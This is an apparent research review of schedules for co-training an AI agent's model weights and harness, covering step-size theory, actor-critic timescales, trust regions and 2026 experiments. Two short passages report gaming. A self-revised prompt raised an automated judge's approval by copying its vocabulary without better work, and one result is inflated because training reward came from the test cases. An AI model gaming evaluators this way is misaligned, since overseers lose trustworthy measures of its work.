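Components that were changed together because they depend on each other also need to be reversed together. Suppose a fault after release drops the new assistant's score from 85 to 65. Restoring both the old model and the old tools brings it back to 70. Restoring only the model gives at best the 62 from the table, and restoring only the tools gives at best 60, so both are worse than leaving the faulty version in place. The team therefore needs to keep the old weights and harness as a matched set, along with a copy of any stored memory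 that the old version could not otherwise read.

A group of changes made together should include only changes that depend on each other, because a large gain from the dependent changes can hide the harm done by an unrelated one.

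## The case that the size and speed of changes matter more than their order

The first section described an assistant whose score fell from 70 to 60 when it got new instructions and a new search tool together, although they were worth two and three points separately. Suppose its developers could put each change only partly into effect. If u is the fraction of the new instructions in use and v is the fraction of the new tool, the simplest formula that fits all four scores is

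J = 70 + 2u + 3v − 15uv.

The score is 60 with both changes fully in effect and 70.35 with a tenth of each. The separate gains shrink to a tenth, but the interaction shrinks to a hundredth because it depends on the product of the two changes. In any system that responds smoothly, the combined effect of small enough changes is therefore close to the sum of their separate effects.

In its strongest form, the third position consists of two claims. The first is that components with a shared goal can safely change together if each step is small enough, given how strongly the components are coupled. The second is that components can also change together if one of them changes slowly enough for the others to keep up. Mathematicians have proved versions of both claims, but the conditions of the proofs are hard to meet when a change is an edit to a prompt or a tool.

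### How far components can move together

The three-component example diverged because every component moved all the way to its best reply. Let n components share the same kind of quadratic loss, with a coupling a between 0 and 1 for every pair, and let each component move only a fraction s of the way:

xᵢ ← (1 − s)xᵢ − s·a·(sum of the other settings).

Any set of errors is a combination of two patterns, which can be checked separately. If all the settings are equal, each round multiplies them by 1 − s(1 + (n − 1)a). If they add up to zero, each round multiplies them by 1 − s(1 − a). Errors die out when both multipliers lie between −1 and 1. For steps up to a full reply, the second always does. The first does only if

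s < 2/(1 + (n − 1)a).

A value of s above 1 would mean overshooting the best reply, so a limit above 1 means that full steps are safe.

| Components | Limit on s when a = 0.8 | Limit on s when a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.244 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.18 |

As before, two strongly coupled components can take full steps and three cannot, but with weak coupling even ten can.

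Half steps are enough to fix the original example. From (1, 1, 1), all three components move together to −0.3, and the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.35, slightly lower than the 0.38 left after a full sequential round.

Small simultaneous steps can also be faster than taking turns. Suppose every change takes a week and simultaneous updates use the best step size. With three components, taking turns eventually shrinks the most persistent error by 28% every three weeks, while simultaneous updates shrink it by 37%. With ten components, the reductions every ten weeks are 5% and 39%. The simultaneous schedule makes ten times as many component updates in those ten weeks, so it saves time without reducing the total number of updates needed.

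The limit depends on the components having a shared goal. No step is small enough for the opposed components with f = xy.

### How many components can move at once

A team could instead keep full steps and limit how many components take them together. *Parallel Coordinate Descent for L1-Regularized Loss Minimization* gives a formula for that number. Its algorithm, Shotgun, picks P of a model's d settings at random in each round and updates them in parallel. The key quantity is ρ, the spectral radius of the matrix of couplings, which runs from 1 for uncorrelated input features to d for exactly correlated ones. Shotgun converges if

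P < d/ρ + 1,

and up to that limit, doubling P roughly halves the number of rounds.

The proof splits the change in the loss into the progress that the updates would make separately and the interference between them. The interference is the sum, over every pair of components, of their coupling times the product of their moves. In the three-component example, each component moves by −2.6. The separate progress changes the loss by −10.14 and the interference changes it by +16.22, so the loss rises by 6.08, from 3.9 to 9.98.

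The formula agrees with the step limit. In the example, ρ is 1 + (n − 1)a. At a coupling of 0.8, the formula allows two updates at once whether there are two, three or ten components. The step limit also allows full steps for two but not for three.

The theorem holds only if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with a known bound on its curvature, and the settings are scaled to be comparable. The algorithm must also choose settings at random, and parallel updates to the same setting must not conflict. The guarantee covers the average result, not every run.

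Under these conditions, the prediction was accurate in the paper's tests on two sets of data from single-pixel cameras. In one, with 4,096 settings and a ρ of about 2,048, the formula allows three parallel updates. In the other, with 1,024 settings and a ρ of about 6.5, it allows 158. In both cases the speed-up was close to the prediction, and Shotgun diverged soon after P passed the limit. The smaller problem could take about 50 times as many simultaneous changes as the larger one, so the number of components is little help in judging how many can safely change at once unless the coupling is also known.

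### Giving one component time to catch up

In some systems the relative speed of two components matters more than the size of their steps. Consider a model with a bias x and a checker that estimates the bias as y. The bias feeds on itself, because the model learns from its own output, and developers correct it in proportion to the checker's estimate:

x ← x + α(2x − 3y)

y ← y + β(x − y)

If the estimate is accurate, y equals x and the bias shrinks. If the estimate lags behind, the bias can grow faster than the correction. The long-run change in the error per round is as follows:

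| Step sizes | Both update at once | Model first, then checker |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 0.1, β = 0.1) | +5.4% | +3.9% |
| Slower model (α = 0.02, β = 0.1) | −2.9% | −3.3% |

Taking turns makes little difference here. When the model and the checker move at the same speed, the error grows whether they update in turn or together, and making both steps smaller only slows the growth. Slowing the model to a fifth of the checker's speed makes both schedules converge. A team could also let the checker catch up completely before each small step of the model, but this also slows the model down.

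The standard example of this idea is actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The version that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, analyse repeats four steps:

1. The actor takes an action, which produces a reward and a new situation.
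2. The algorithm calculates a surprise: the reward, minus the average reward, plus the critic's value for the new situation, minus its value for the old one.
3. The critic adjusts its estimate in proportion to the surprise, with step size β.
4. The actor makes the action more likely if the surprise was positive and less likely if it was negative, with step size α.

The actor and the critic both change in every round, and each depends on the other. The critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing, and the actor follows estimates that are partly out of date. Making the actor's step size α much smaller than the critic's step size β addresses both problems. The policy is then nearly fixed while the critic learns. By the time the actor has moved a noticeable distance, the critic has caught up, so its estimates are close to correct for the current policy.

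According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the general theory dates from work by Borkar in 1997, which Konda and Tsitsiklis applied to actor-critic learning in 2000. The main condition, as summarized in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), is that the fast component must settle at a single stable point when the slow one is held fixed, and that this point must shift continuously as the slow one changes. The slow component then behaves as if the fast one were always at that point.

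The step sizes must also meet three conditions. Each component's step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the component can move as far as it needs to. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise averages out. The ratio of the slow step to the fast step must approach zero. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) gives one pair of sequences that qualifies, 1/(n + 1) for the slow component and log(n + 2)/(n + 2) for the fast one. The fast steps are about seven times larger than the slow ones after a thousand updates and 14 times larger after a million, so the ratio can approach zero very slowly.

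The same paper proves convergence for a version with the roles reversed, with a fast actor and a slow critic. The roles can't always be reversed, however. In the checker example, the model cannot be the fast component because the bias would grow without limit if the checker's estimate stayed fixed.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence only to a policy where the slope of the average reward is close to zero, which may not be the best policy. A further error remains if the critic's formula is too simple to represent the true values. The proof also assumes a critic that is linear in fixed features, a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, and enough exploration. The large neural networks in today's agents do not meet the first assumption.

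A slower actor changes the critic's target less but takes longer to improve. Wu, Zhang and colleagues balance these effects with step sizes that shrink as t^(−3/5) for the actor and t^(−2/5) for the critic. The number of samples needed to bring the squared slope down to at most ε then grows as ε^(−2.5), ignoring logarithms.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) shows that a constant ratio below a threshold is enough, so the ratio does not have to approach zero. The number of samples then grows only as ε^(−2). Making ε ten times smaller requires 100 times as many samples under this bound, compared with about 316 times under the two-timescale bound and 10,000 times under bounds for methods that re-estimate the critic from scratch before each actor step.

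The checker example has the same kind of threshold, since the model has to move slightly less than half as fast as the checker. *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) also covers constant ratios, using a result from control theory. Actor movement causes critic error, which in turn misdirects the actor, but an error dies out if it shrinks each time it goes round this loop. The threshold in Chen and Zhao's proof depends on properties of the problem that a team would rarely know, so the team would have to find a safe ratio by trial.

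### Limits on how far a policy may move

Trust regions apply the same principle to a single policy. Before an update, an algorithm can only estimate the new policy's reward from situations that the old policy encountered. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* restates the standard guarantee for one agent:

true reward ≥ estimated reward − 4ξγα²/(1 − γ)².

Here α is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any situation, ξ is the largest advantage of any action, and γ is the discount factor. As α shrinks, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to α, but the penalty shrinks in proportion to α². A small enough step in a good direction therefore improves the policy, for the same reason that making only a tenth of each change improved the assistant.

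The argument extends to several agents. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) notes that when all the agents' policies change little enough, each can improve by considering only its own objective. But small individual changes add up. If ten agents each independently change their action 10% of the time, at least one acts differently 65% of the time. To keep the team's total change within δ, *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* gives each of N agents a limit of δ/N. If each of the ten agents changed its action only 1% of the time, at least one would act differently less than 10% of the time.

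Experiments on StarCraft II tasks support this. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which replaces the strict trust region with clipping. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a range such as 0.9 to 1.1. When every agent used that range, the team's total change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Training improved steadily with this range but soon stalled with much wider ones, especially on maps with many agents. Very narrow ranges also failed, because the updates became too small to improve the policy.

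These experiments are better evidence than the paper's own theorem about separately limited agents. In that theorem, as in the guarantee in *SAT*, the penalty can outweigh the gain no matter how small the steps are.

Within a single language model, which produces a response one token at a time, limiting the change at each token can also fail to limit the change across the whole response. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider a 4,096-token response in which the new and old models diverge by at most 0.0001 at each token, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. This allows the probabilities to shift by about 0.7 percentage points per token, which could alter an average of 29 tokens per response. The classical bound on the error in the estimated reward is then 1,677, although the reward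 cannot exceed 1. Their tighter bounds are between 4.1 and 8.2, still too large to guarantee an improvement. They propose leaving an entire response out of training if any token in it exceeds the limit.

The effect of a limit also depends on how it measures the size of a change. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipping suits language models badly because their vocabularies contain many rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.002%, the ratio of new to old probability is 2, and clipping would block the change even though it hardly matters. If another token's probability falls from 90% to 75%, the ratio is 0.83, so a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 permits this much larger change in probability. The paper recommends limiting the change in the probabilities directly. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement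 Learning* (2026) adds that early tokens need stricter limits because later tokens depend on them, and it sets a cumulative limit for the response as well as a limit for each token.

### When the change is an edit

The main objection to this position is that it assumes the changes are smooth and that we know how strongly the components affect one another. Nobody has a full set of those measurements for an agent's prompt, tools and weights. Ten components have 45 pairs, and measuring one pair takes four test runs. Small steps make the measurement harder, because an interaction that shrinks to a hundredth of its size is likely to be lost in the noise.

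If the loss is quadratic and has a minimum, a safe step size can be chosen without knowing the coupling. With the components scaled as in the example, ρ cannot exceed n, so any step below 2/n is safe. For ten components, that bound is 0.2, close to the limit of 0.244 for a coupling of 0.8. When the coupling is weak, the bound is much smaller than necessary, since full steps would be safe at a coupling of 0.1. The Shotgun paper mentions a similar rule, dividing the step by the number of parallel updates, and rejects it as too slow in practice.

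The assumption that steps are smooth is a bigger problem. A team cannot install a tenth of a tool, and halving the length of an edit may not halve its effect. Some developers of self-revising agents limit the number of edits instead. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to propose edits to another model's skill document. At each step, it applies only the few highest-ranked edits, a cap called a "textual learning rate", and keeps the result only if it scores higher on held-out tasks.

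With a cap of four edits, scores on three sets of tasks were 1.8 to 4.0 points higher than without a cap. But scores showed no clear trend between a cap of one edit and a cap of 16, though a trend would be expected if the cap worked by limiting step size. It is also uncertain whether having any cap helps. On one set of maths questions, scores with the cap of four were 61.3 in one comparison and 56.5 in another, a larger difference than the cap made on any of the three sets. The check on held-out tasks may account for much of the method's stability, since the final documents contained only one to four accepted edits.

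The number of edits is also a rough measure of a change's size. *DUET* (2026), which updates a problem-solving agent and a grading agent in turn, lowers its cap on edits from four to two during training. For prompts, it counts any unbroken block of changed text as one edit, so a single edit can be a word or a page. After one retry, it accepts revisions with up to twice the permitted number of edits.

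Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes limits on text from limits on behaviour and points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may change it little. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

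A better equivalent of a step limit would therefore measure changes in behaviour. A team could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and reject a revision that changes the outcome on more than, say, 5% of them, unless the team has a specific reason to accept a larger change. The team would also need to compare each version with a much older one, because twenty revisions that each change 2% of outcomes could together change 40%.

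Some discrete changes can also be introduced gradually. If a new harness is used in 10% of training sessions at first and more later, the training data shift slowly, even though each of those sessions uses the whole harness. This does not help with a mismatched pair such as the XML model and the JSON harness, because every session that combines them fails.

Differences in speed are easier to apply to agents than step sizes are. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats prompts, tools and other harness text as "fast weights" and the model's parameters as "slow weights". *WHALE* gets better results from short alternating phases than from one long pass per component, which also suggests that neither component should get far ahead of the other. However, the convergence theorem does not apply here, because the fast component has no single settling point that shifts continuously. A search for a better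 prompt can end at different prompts on different runs, and a small change to the control code can make a very different prompt the best one.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested a version of this idea on agents built around small models with fixed weights. Their system revises prompts frequently and considers a change to the control code only when prompt revisions stop helping. It adopts the new code only if accuracy on held-out tasks rises by more than two percentage points, and then revises the prompts again to suit it. When the models could change the control code from the start, progress was erratic. In one case, a model rewrote a working procedure and left out essential information about the task. The code still ran, but accuracy fell.

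PACE outscored two alternatives, one that changed only prompts and one that changed only control code, in all 12 combinations of three models and four sets of tasks. It beat the better alternative by up to 5.4%. These results support revising the riskier component less often and testing it more strictly, but they do not show that the difference in speed produced the gains, because neither alternative changed both components. PACE also changes prompts and code in turn, so its success is equally consistent with the case for sequential change.

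## Is it safer to take turns? Experiments that train a model and its harness

In 2026, several research groups trained a model and revised its harness in the same experiment, providing the most direct evidence on whether taking turns is safer. An ideal test would compare three schedules with the same model, tasks, training methods and budget: simultaneous changes, short alternating phases, and stagewise training, which completes one component before starting the next. No group ran all three schedules. Still, the experiments show that alternating updates can fail badly and that simultaneous updates can be stable. They also suggest that the length of each phase and the checks between phases matter at least as much as whether the components take turns.

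### A run that took turns and collapsed

The worst failure happened in a system whose models were trained in turns. *JoMoHa* describes an experiment with two language models of about nine billion parameters each. The Engineer writes the code for a harness, and the Solver uses that harness to work on tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The researchers trained the two models in long, separate phases and saved the Solver's weights and a harness at each stage.

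| Stage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Start | 83.0% |
| 1 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 3 | 48.5% |
| 4 | 31.5% |

These scores alone do not show whether the Solver had become worse or the harness no longer suited it. To find out, the researchers tested the Solver weights from stages 2 and 3, both with the stage 2 harness and without any learned harness.

| Solver weights | No learned harness | Stage 2 harness | Effect of the harness |
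|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Stage 3 | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |
| Change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

With the stage 2 harness, success was 47.5 points lower with the later weights than with the earlier ones. Without a learned harness, it was still 34.5 points lower, so that part of the drop is lost ability. The other 13.0 points are lost compatibility, because the harness lowered the earlier Solver's success by 4 points and the later Solver's by 17. This difference is the interaction defined in the first section (31.0 − 48.0 − 78.5 + 82.5 = −13.0).

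A bug in the harness explains the case mentioned earlier, in which outdated guidance made a later model run out of turns. The chore was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness was supposed to track finished steps and guide the Solver to the next one, but its code looked for the latest action under the wrong name. As a result, it never registered that the sponge was clean and kept sending the later Solver back to find and clean it. The earlier Solver had finished the chore in 14 turns with the same faulty harness, so the bug was already there at stage 2 but did no harm on this chore until the Solver changed.

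The run's score fell 30 points between stages 2 and 3 because the Solver lost 34.5 points of ability, which a 4.5-point improvement in the effect of the harness partly offset. A stale harness did not cause this collapse. The larger fall of 47.5 points comes from pairing the new weights with an old harness, but in the run the stage 3 Solver had a new one. It scored 48.5% with that harness and 48.0% without a harness, so revising the harness had removed the mismatch.

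The cause of the Solver's large loss of ability is less certain. *JoMoHa* suggests that bad guidance from mismatched harnesses spoiled the records the Solver learned from. This is plausible, since the Solver reached 89.5% when trained without a learned harness. Overspecialization to the stage 2 harness alone does not explain the loss, because the Solver did no better with that harness than without it. But nobody repeated the alternating run, and a single training run can collapse for unrelated reasons.

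### Training both models at once

The researchers also trained the Engineer and the Solver at the same time. In each of 144 rounds, the system made eight attempts at tasks. For each attempt, the Engineer wrote a harness, the Solver worked under it, and both models learned from the result. This plain version of joint training avoided the collapse and finished at 88.5%. It did no better than training the Solver alone, at 89.5%, or training the Solver while an Engineer with fixed weights kept writing new harnesses, at 90.5%. The breakdown by type of chore implies that the test had 200 tasks, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

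Four additions brought joint training to 97.0%, each addressing a difficulty that arises when two models learn together. Two of them concern the critics, which predict each model's expected reward.

| Addition | How it works | Score when added alone |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Each critic also receives the task's identifier, the training version and the conditions of the attempt | 92.5% |
| ValueNorm | Each critic has its own reward scale, because the Engineer writes once and the Solver acts many times | 91.5% |
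| Peer | An attempt counts for more or less, by a factor of 0.5 to 2, depending on how likely the partner would now be to produce the same output | 92.0% |
| Schedule | After every two joint rounds, the Solver trains alone for one round | 92.0% |

The last addition gives the Solver a little time to catch up by updating it three times for every two updates to the Engineer. With all the additions, the system solved 17 more tasks out of 200, about three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Each addition on its own accounted for six to eight tasks, too few to show which ones matter.

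Coordinated training also made the system less sensitive to old versions. The researchers saved Solvers and harnesses at rounds 48 and 144 and tested them in every combination:

| Harness | Round 48 Solver | Round 144 Solver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Round 48 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Round 144 | 95.0% | 96.5% |

The older harness still added 3.5 points to the newer Solver's score. In the alternating run, an old harness had taken 17 points away.

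Plain joint training is the fairest comparison with the alternating run, because neither used the four additions. Joint training finished at 88.5% and the alternating run at 31.5%. But the alternating run had reached 90.5% after one stage, so stopping there would have produced an agent at least as good as the jointly trained one. The two runs may also have had different budgets. On the paper's other two sets of tasks, a simulated shop and database questions, the coordinated method led an alternating baseline by less than three points, compared with 16.5 on ALFWorld. That baseline used a different training method, so the gaps do not measure the effect of timing alone.

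*HarnessX*, which also updates the harness and the weights together, did not collapse either. Several features keep the two from drifting far apart. The system discards stored records after four rounds and takes only five training steps per round. When the model trains on an old record, its input includes the prompts and tool descriptions of the harness that produced that record.

The gains described earlier from training the weights as well as the harness had shrunk slightly by the final round, to 3.4 and 4.0 points. Because each set also has only about 100 tasks, these gains are weak evidence of an improvement, but they show that changing components at the same time doesn't have to ruin a system.

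### How long each turn should last

If long phases contributed to the collapse in *JoMoHa*, shorter ones should help. *WHALE* tested this on a model with two billion parameters, using competition maths problems that allow Python and questions that require searching Wikipedia. In a weight phase, the model attempts each training problem eight times and learns from its correct attempts. In a harness phase, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, writes three candidate harnesses per search round. The system tries each candidate on 256 tasks and keeps the best harness found so far.

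The standard schedule alternates between training the weights for 0.6 of a pass through the training problems and running six rounds of harness search. The stagewise version finishes training the weights before it searches for a harness. Alternating scored 48.34% on the search questions and 24.79% on maths, compared with 43.02% and 15.63% for stagewise training. It passed the final stagewise scores with 29% as many attempts on the search questions and 49% as many on maths.

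*WHALE* attributes the difference to over-optimizing one component against another that later changes. In the stagewise maths run, the harness search kept improving its score on its own 256 tasks but added only 0.21 points on the test. Weight training can also make previously useless harness revisions useful. The original model hit its length limit on 96% of maths problems, and no harness could do much about that. With the original weights, 46,080 attempts to find a better harness raised the share of answers in the required format by 0.6 percentage points. After one short phase of weight training, a search using a tenth as many attempts raised it by 3.5 points.

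The researchers then varied the length of the phases:

| Weight training per cycle (passes) | Harness search per cycle (rounds) | Search questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 46.63% | 16.67% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 50.09% | 28.33% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 48.84% | 17.92% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 48.34% | 24.79% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 45.93% | 24.79% |

On both sets, the best fixed schedule combined short weight phases with six rounds of harness search. Longer cycles did no better on maths and did worse on the search questions. But on maths, training became unstable when the harness phases were very short. With 0.2 passes and two rounds of harness search, the system adopted a harness that had scored well by luck, the model then adapted to it, and the researchers had to stop the run. The same schedule caused no such trouble on the search questions, where it still beat stagewise training.

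A phase therefore has to be long enough to distinguish an improvement from luck, but short enough that neither component adapts too closely to a version of the other that is about to change. *WHALE* also tested a rule that ends a phase when its training score stops improving. This rule scored 52.82% on the search questions, better than every fixed schedule, and 26.46% on maths, second to the best fixed schedule. Its phases typically lasted about a quarter of a pass and seven rounds of search, close to those of the best fixed schedule.

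The search results are more reliable than the maths results because the search test has 700 questions and the maths test has 60 problems. The reported scores are each run's best on the test itself, which inflates them all. *WHALE* compares short turns with long ones and does not compare taking turns with changing the model and harness simultaneously.

Long phases are not always harmful. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent chose after each run whether to revise the harness or train the weights, with the other held fixed. The agent revised the harness until progress stalled and then switched to the weights, which is close to stagewise training. On a test of matching Chinese court cases to one of 191 criminal charges, harness changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and weight training then raised it to 70.1%. The second gain is probably inflated, because the training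 reward came from running the model's scripts on the test cases.

*Co-Harness* used two rounds of alternation, with models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. It accepted a harness revision only if it reduced the targeted failure without harming other behaviour. Average accuracy on three sets of 30 competition problems was 58.5% after an initial harness revision, 73.5% after one full round and 78.9% after two. Accuracy rose for every combination of model and problem set. But neither *Co-Harness* nor Hebbar and colleagues tested the same methods on a different schedule, so their gains are evidence for improving both components but not for doing so in turns.

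### Testing a harness before training on it

A bad harness does more damage if the model goes on to learn from it. *VACE* guards against this with the validation gate described earlier, which adopts a revised harness only if the newly trained weights score higher with it than with the old one. The researchers compared this schedule with others, using a nine-billion-parameter model on questions about documents (OfficeQA) and business workflows (AutomationBench).

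| Method | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| Harness changes only | 35.3% | 61.6% |
| Weight training only | 38.8% | 66.1% |
| Harness first, then weights | 40.7% | 65.4% |
| Alternating without the gate | 40.7% | 68.3% |
| Alternating with the gate | 45.3% | 75.2% |

The gate added 4.6 points on the first set and about 7 on the second, more than alternation alone gained over the harness-first schedule. Ungated alternation tied with that schedule on OfficeQA and beat it by three points on AutomationBench.

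Of the 44 revisions the system proposed, 25 raised the validation score, 17 lowered it and two made no difference. One rejected revision lowered the OfficeQA score from 60.4% to 49.1%. Without the gate, the next phase of training would have used the harness with that revision.

The count of 17 is weak evidence of harm, because chance alone would make about half the revisions look harmful even if none had any real effect. The OfficeQA validation set has only 53 questions, so that large drop was six questions. The improvement in test scores is better evidence for the gate, but on OfficeQA it is five questions out of 109. The researchers tested each finished agent three times but trained only one per method, so the results do not show how much scores vary between training runs.

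The gate also checks only the harness. On OfficeQA, the validation score peaked at 60.4% and ended at 47.2%. Apart from noise, the weight updates must have caused this decline, because the system never adopted a harness that scored lower than the current one. The final comparison does not reflect the loss, because the researchers tested the version with the best validation score. A team that gates harness revisions should therefore gate new weights too, or at least keep the old weights.

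A gate is less reliable when the evidence behind it is weak. *WHALE* also uses a gate: a new harness must outscore the current one on 256 training tasks. The lucky harness in the unstable maths run still passed. When a model solves very few problems, a few lucky answers can decide which harness scores higher.

Gates can also miss harm that builds up slowly. The gate in *HarnessX*, which protects tasks the agent could already solve, counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If the chance of success per attempt falls from 90% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts falls only from 99% to 84%, so the gate will often miss the decline.

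In one run on simulated telecom dialogues, the system added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. Success rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7%. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7% because the rules had begun to conflict. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and every reminder had passed the gate. Two rounds later, the system recovered by replacing the accumulated reminders.

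### Replacing the harness gradually

Even a good new harness can disrupt training if it replaces the old one all at once. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) kept up to eight harnesses in use while training one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to repair software. A stronger model read records of the attempts, wrote revised harnesses and added these to the pool. A scheduler gave each new harness a trial, then sent more attempts to the harnesses that performed well. The model therefore trained on a mixture of harnesses that changed gradually.

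The researchers compared this with three alternatives, each trained for 30 steps and tested once on 110 software tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Several harnesses in use | 28 |
| Choose a harness first, then train the weights | 25 |
| Train the weights with the original harness | 22 |
| One harness, revised between phases of weight training | 21 |

The last method is ordinary alternation, with a chance to revise the harness every four steps. It solved one fewer task than never revising the harness. Chen and colleagues suggest that replacing the only harness abruptly shifts the training data and the rewards, but they acknowledge that their results do not establish this.

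The gap of seven tasks is only about 1.1 standard errors, and each method was trained only once. The pool may also have done better because it selected better harnesses, rather than because it changed them more gradually. In the main software experiments, a revision had to pass a check of its structure before it was used, but it did not have to improve the score. A pool can send fewer attempts to a poor revision, whereas a system with one harness has no other harness to use.

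A longer experiment, with 150 steps, gives stronger evidence for changing both components. On a separate set of 500 software tasks, the agent with trained weights and a pool of harnesses solved 59.8%, compared with 52.0% for harness search alone and 49.8% for weight training alone. The experiment did not include a version that alternated between training the weights and changing the harness.

Using a pool of harnesses does not guarantee stability either. In an earlier run with several harnesses, Chen and colleagues tested the model's weights every ten steps on the same 32 development tasks, always with the same basic harness. The model solved 8 tasks in the first test, then 6, 8 and 1. It may have lost ability, or it may have adapted to the newer harnesses and become worse at using the basic one. The researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

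*HarnessX* provides a more striking case for keeping several harnesses, from an experiment in which the model's weights never changed. A system that revised one harness for 103 varied research tasks reached 73.8% in the fourth round, then fell to 49.5% by the fifteenth as small losses from successive revisions accumulated. When the system could instead keep several variants and send each task to the one that had worked best on similar tasks, it finished at 87.4%. Performance can therefore fall by 24 points even when only one component changes, one revision at a time.

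Abrupt changes can also come from the weights. In the imitation experiment by Yu and colleagues, described earlier, both versions updated the weights after the harness. Success was still 16.6 points lower when the model imitated whole sessions than when it learned from single-step corrections, so the difference came from the kind of weight update.

After imitation, the model used the harness's calculation recipe in 76% of its sessions, up from 31%, so it had not forgotten how to use the harness. But planning errors, such as checking finished work endlessly, rose from 1.1% of failures to 14.6%, compared with 1.8% after single-step corrections. Imitation caused a similar rise under the original harness, but there the model gained more from its new knowledge than it lost to planning errors. A second small model, Gemma 4, also did worse on a set of website tasks after imitation, with its score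 falling from 55.6% to 41.1%.

### Why some runs stayed stable

Whether a run took turns does not predict whether it was stable. The run that collapsed in *JoMoHa* and the run that the *WHALE* researchers stopped both alternated, while plain joint training and *HarnessX* changed both components at once and stayed stable. Phase length does not fully explain the results either. Alternation with a single harness brought no benefit in the software experiment despite short phases, while Hebbar and colleagues made large gains with long ones.

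A more general explanation is that training goes wrong when a change shifts the training data a lot and the model keeps learning from that data before anyone detects the harm. Long phases let the model learn more under a bad harness. A gate can prevent that learning if it tests enough tasks. A pool limits the share of the data that any one harness can affect.

This would also explain why plain joint training in *JoMoHa* was stable even though it didn't test whether each harness helped. The Engineer wrote a new harness for every attempt, so the Solver always learned from a mixture of harnesses, and that mixture changed only as fast as the Engineer's weights did. In this respect, simultaneous training was more gradual than the alternating run, which could switch the Solver from one harness to another between phases.

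However, this explanation fits results that were already known, and no experiment has varied phase length, gating and abruptness separately. A useful test would train the same model with one harness and with a pool of harnesses, with and without a gate, and in short and long phases. It would also need a version that updates the model and harness simultaneously, with the same number of updates.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If the true success rates were 25.5% and 19.1%, as in the software comparison, each method would need about 340 tasks for the gap to reach two standard errors, even ignoring differences between training runs. Of these studies, only the one by Yu and colleagues averages its main finding, the harm from imitation, over several training runs. That finding is also the best established, since the harm appeared on all seven sets of tasks.

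Most of the models had only 2 to 35 billion parameters, and larger ones may depend less on a particular harness. When Yu and colleagues put the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro into the harness they had developed around the small model, Gemini's success rate rose from 84.4% to 93.6% without retraining. If strong models generally adapt this well, a mismatch between model and harness that ruins a small model's training may do much less harm to a large model's.

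## Are the failures new in kind? Evidence from unstable training

Ordinary training is the strongest counterexample to the rule of changing one component at a time. Each training step changes all of a large language model's billions of weights at once, usually without harm. When training does become unstable, researchers can often find the cause by repeating the run with one factor altered. Unstable runs are therefore a good place to look for failures of a new kind, meaning failures that no single change produces, that do not occur when components are updated in sequence, and that differ in form from known faults. Several cases meet the first condition, very few meet the second, and none meets all three.

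### Why changing every weight at once usually works

A training algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly while the others stayed fixed. This gives a slope for each weight, and each step moves every weight a short distance down its own slope. Because all the weights move at once, the prediction is slightly wrong. But the interaction between small changes is much smaller than the changes themselves, as it was for the assistant that received a tenth of each change. The algorithm also recalculates every slope after each step, so no weight is adjusted for long based on old values of the others.

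In *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville discuss a chain of multiplied weights, a simple model of a deep network in which adding up the effects of individual changes can give the wrong total. Suppose there are ten weights, each equal to 1, so their product, the output, is also 1. Raising any one weight to 1.1 adds 0.1 to the output, so adding the separate effects predicts that raising all ten will give an output of 2. The actual output is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. Interactions between pairs of weights account for 0.45 of the 0.59 difference, and interactions among larger groups account for the rest. If each weight increases by only 0.01, the predicted output is 1.1 and the actual output is about 1.105.

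Suppose the target for the output is 2, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. If all ten weights follow their slopes together, the output never settles:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 2.59 | 0.66 | 1.67 | 2.72 | 0.48 |

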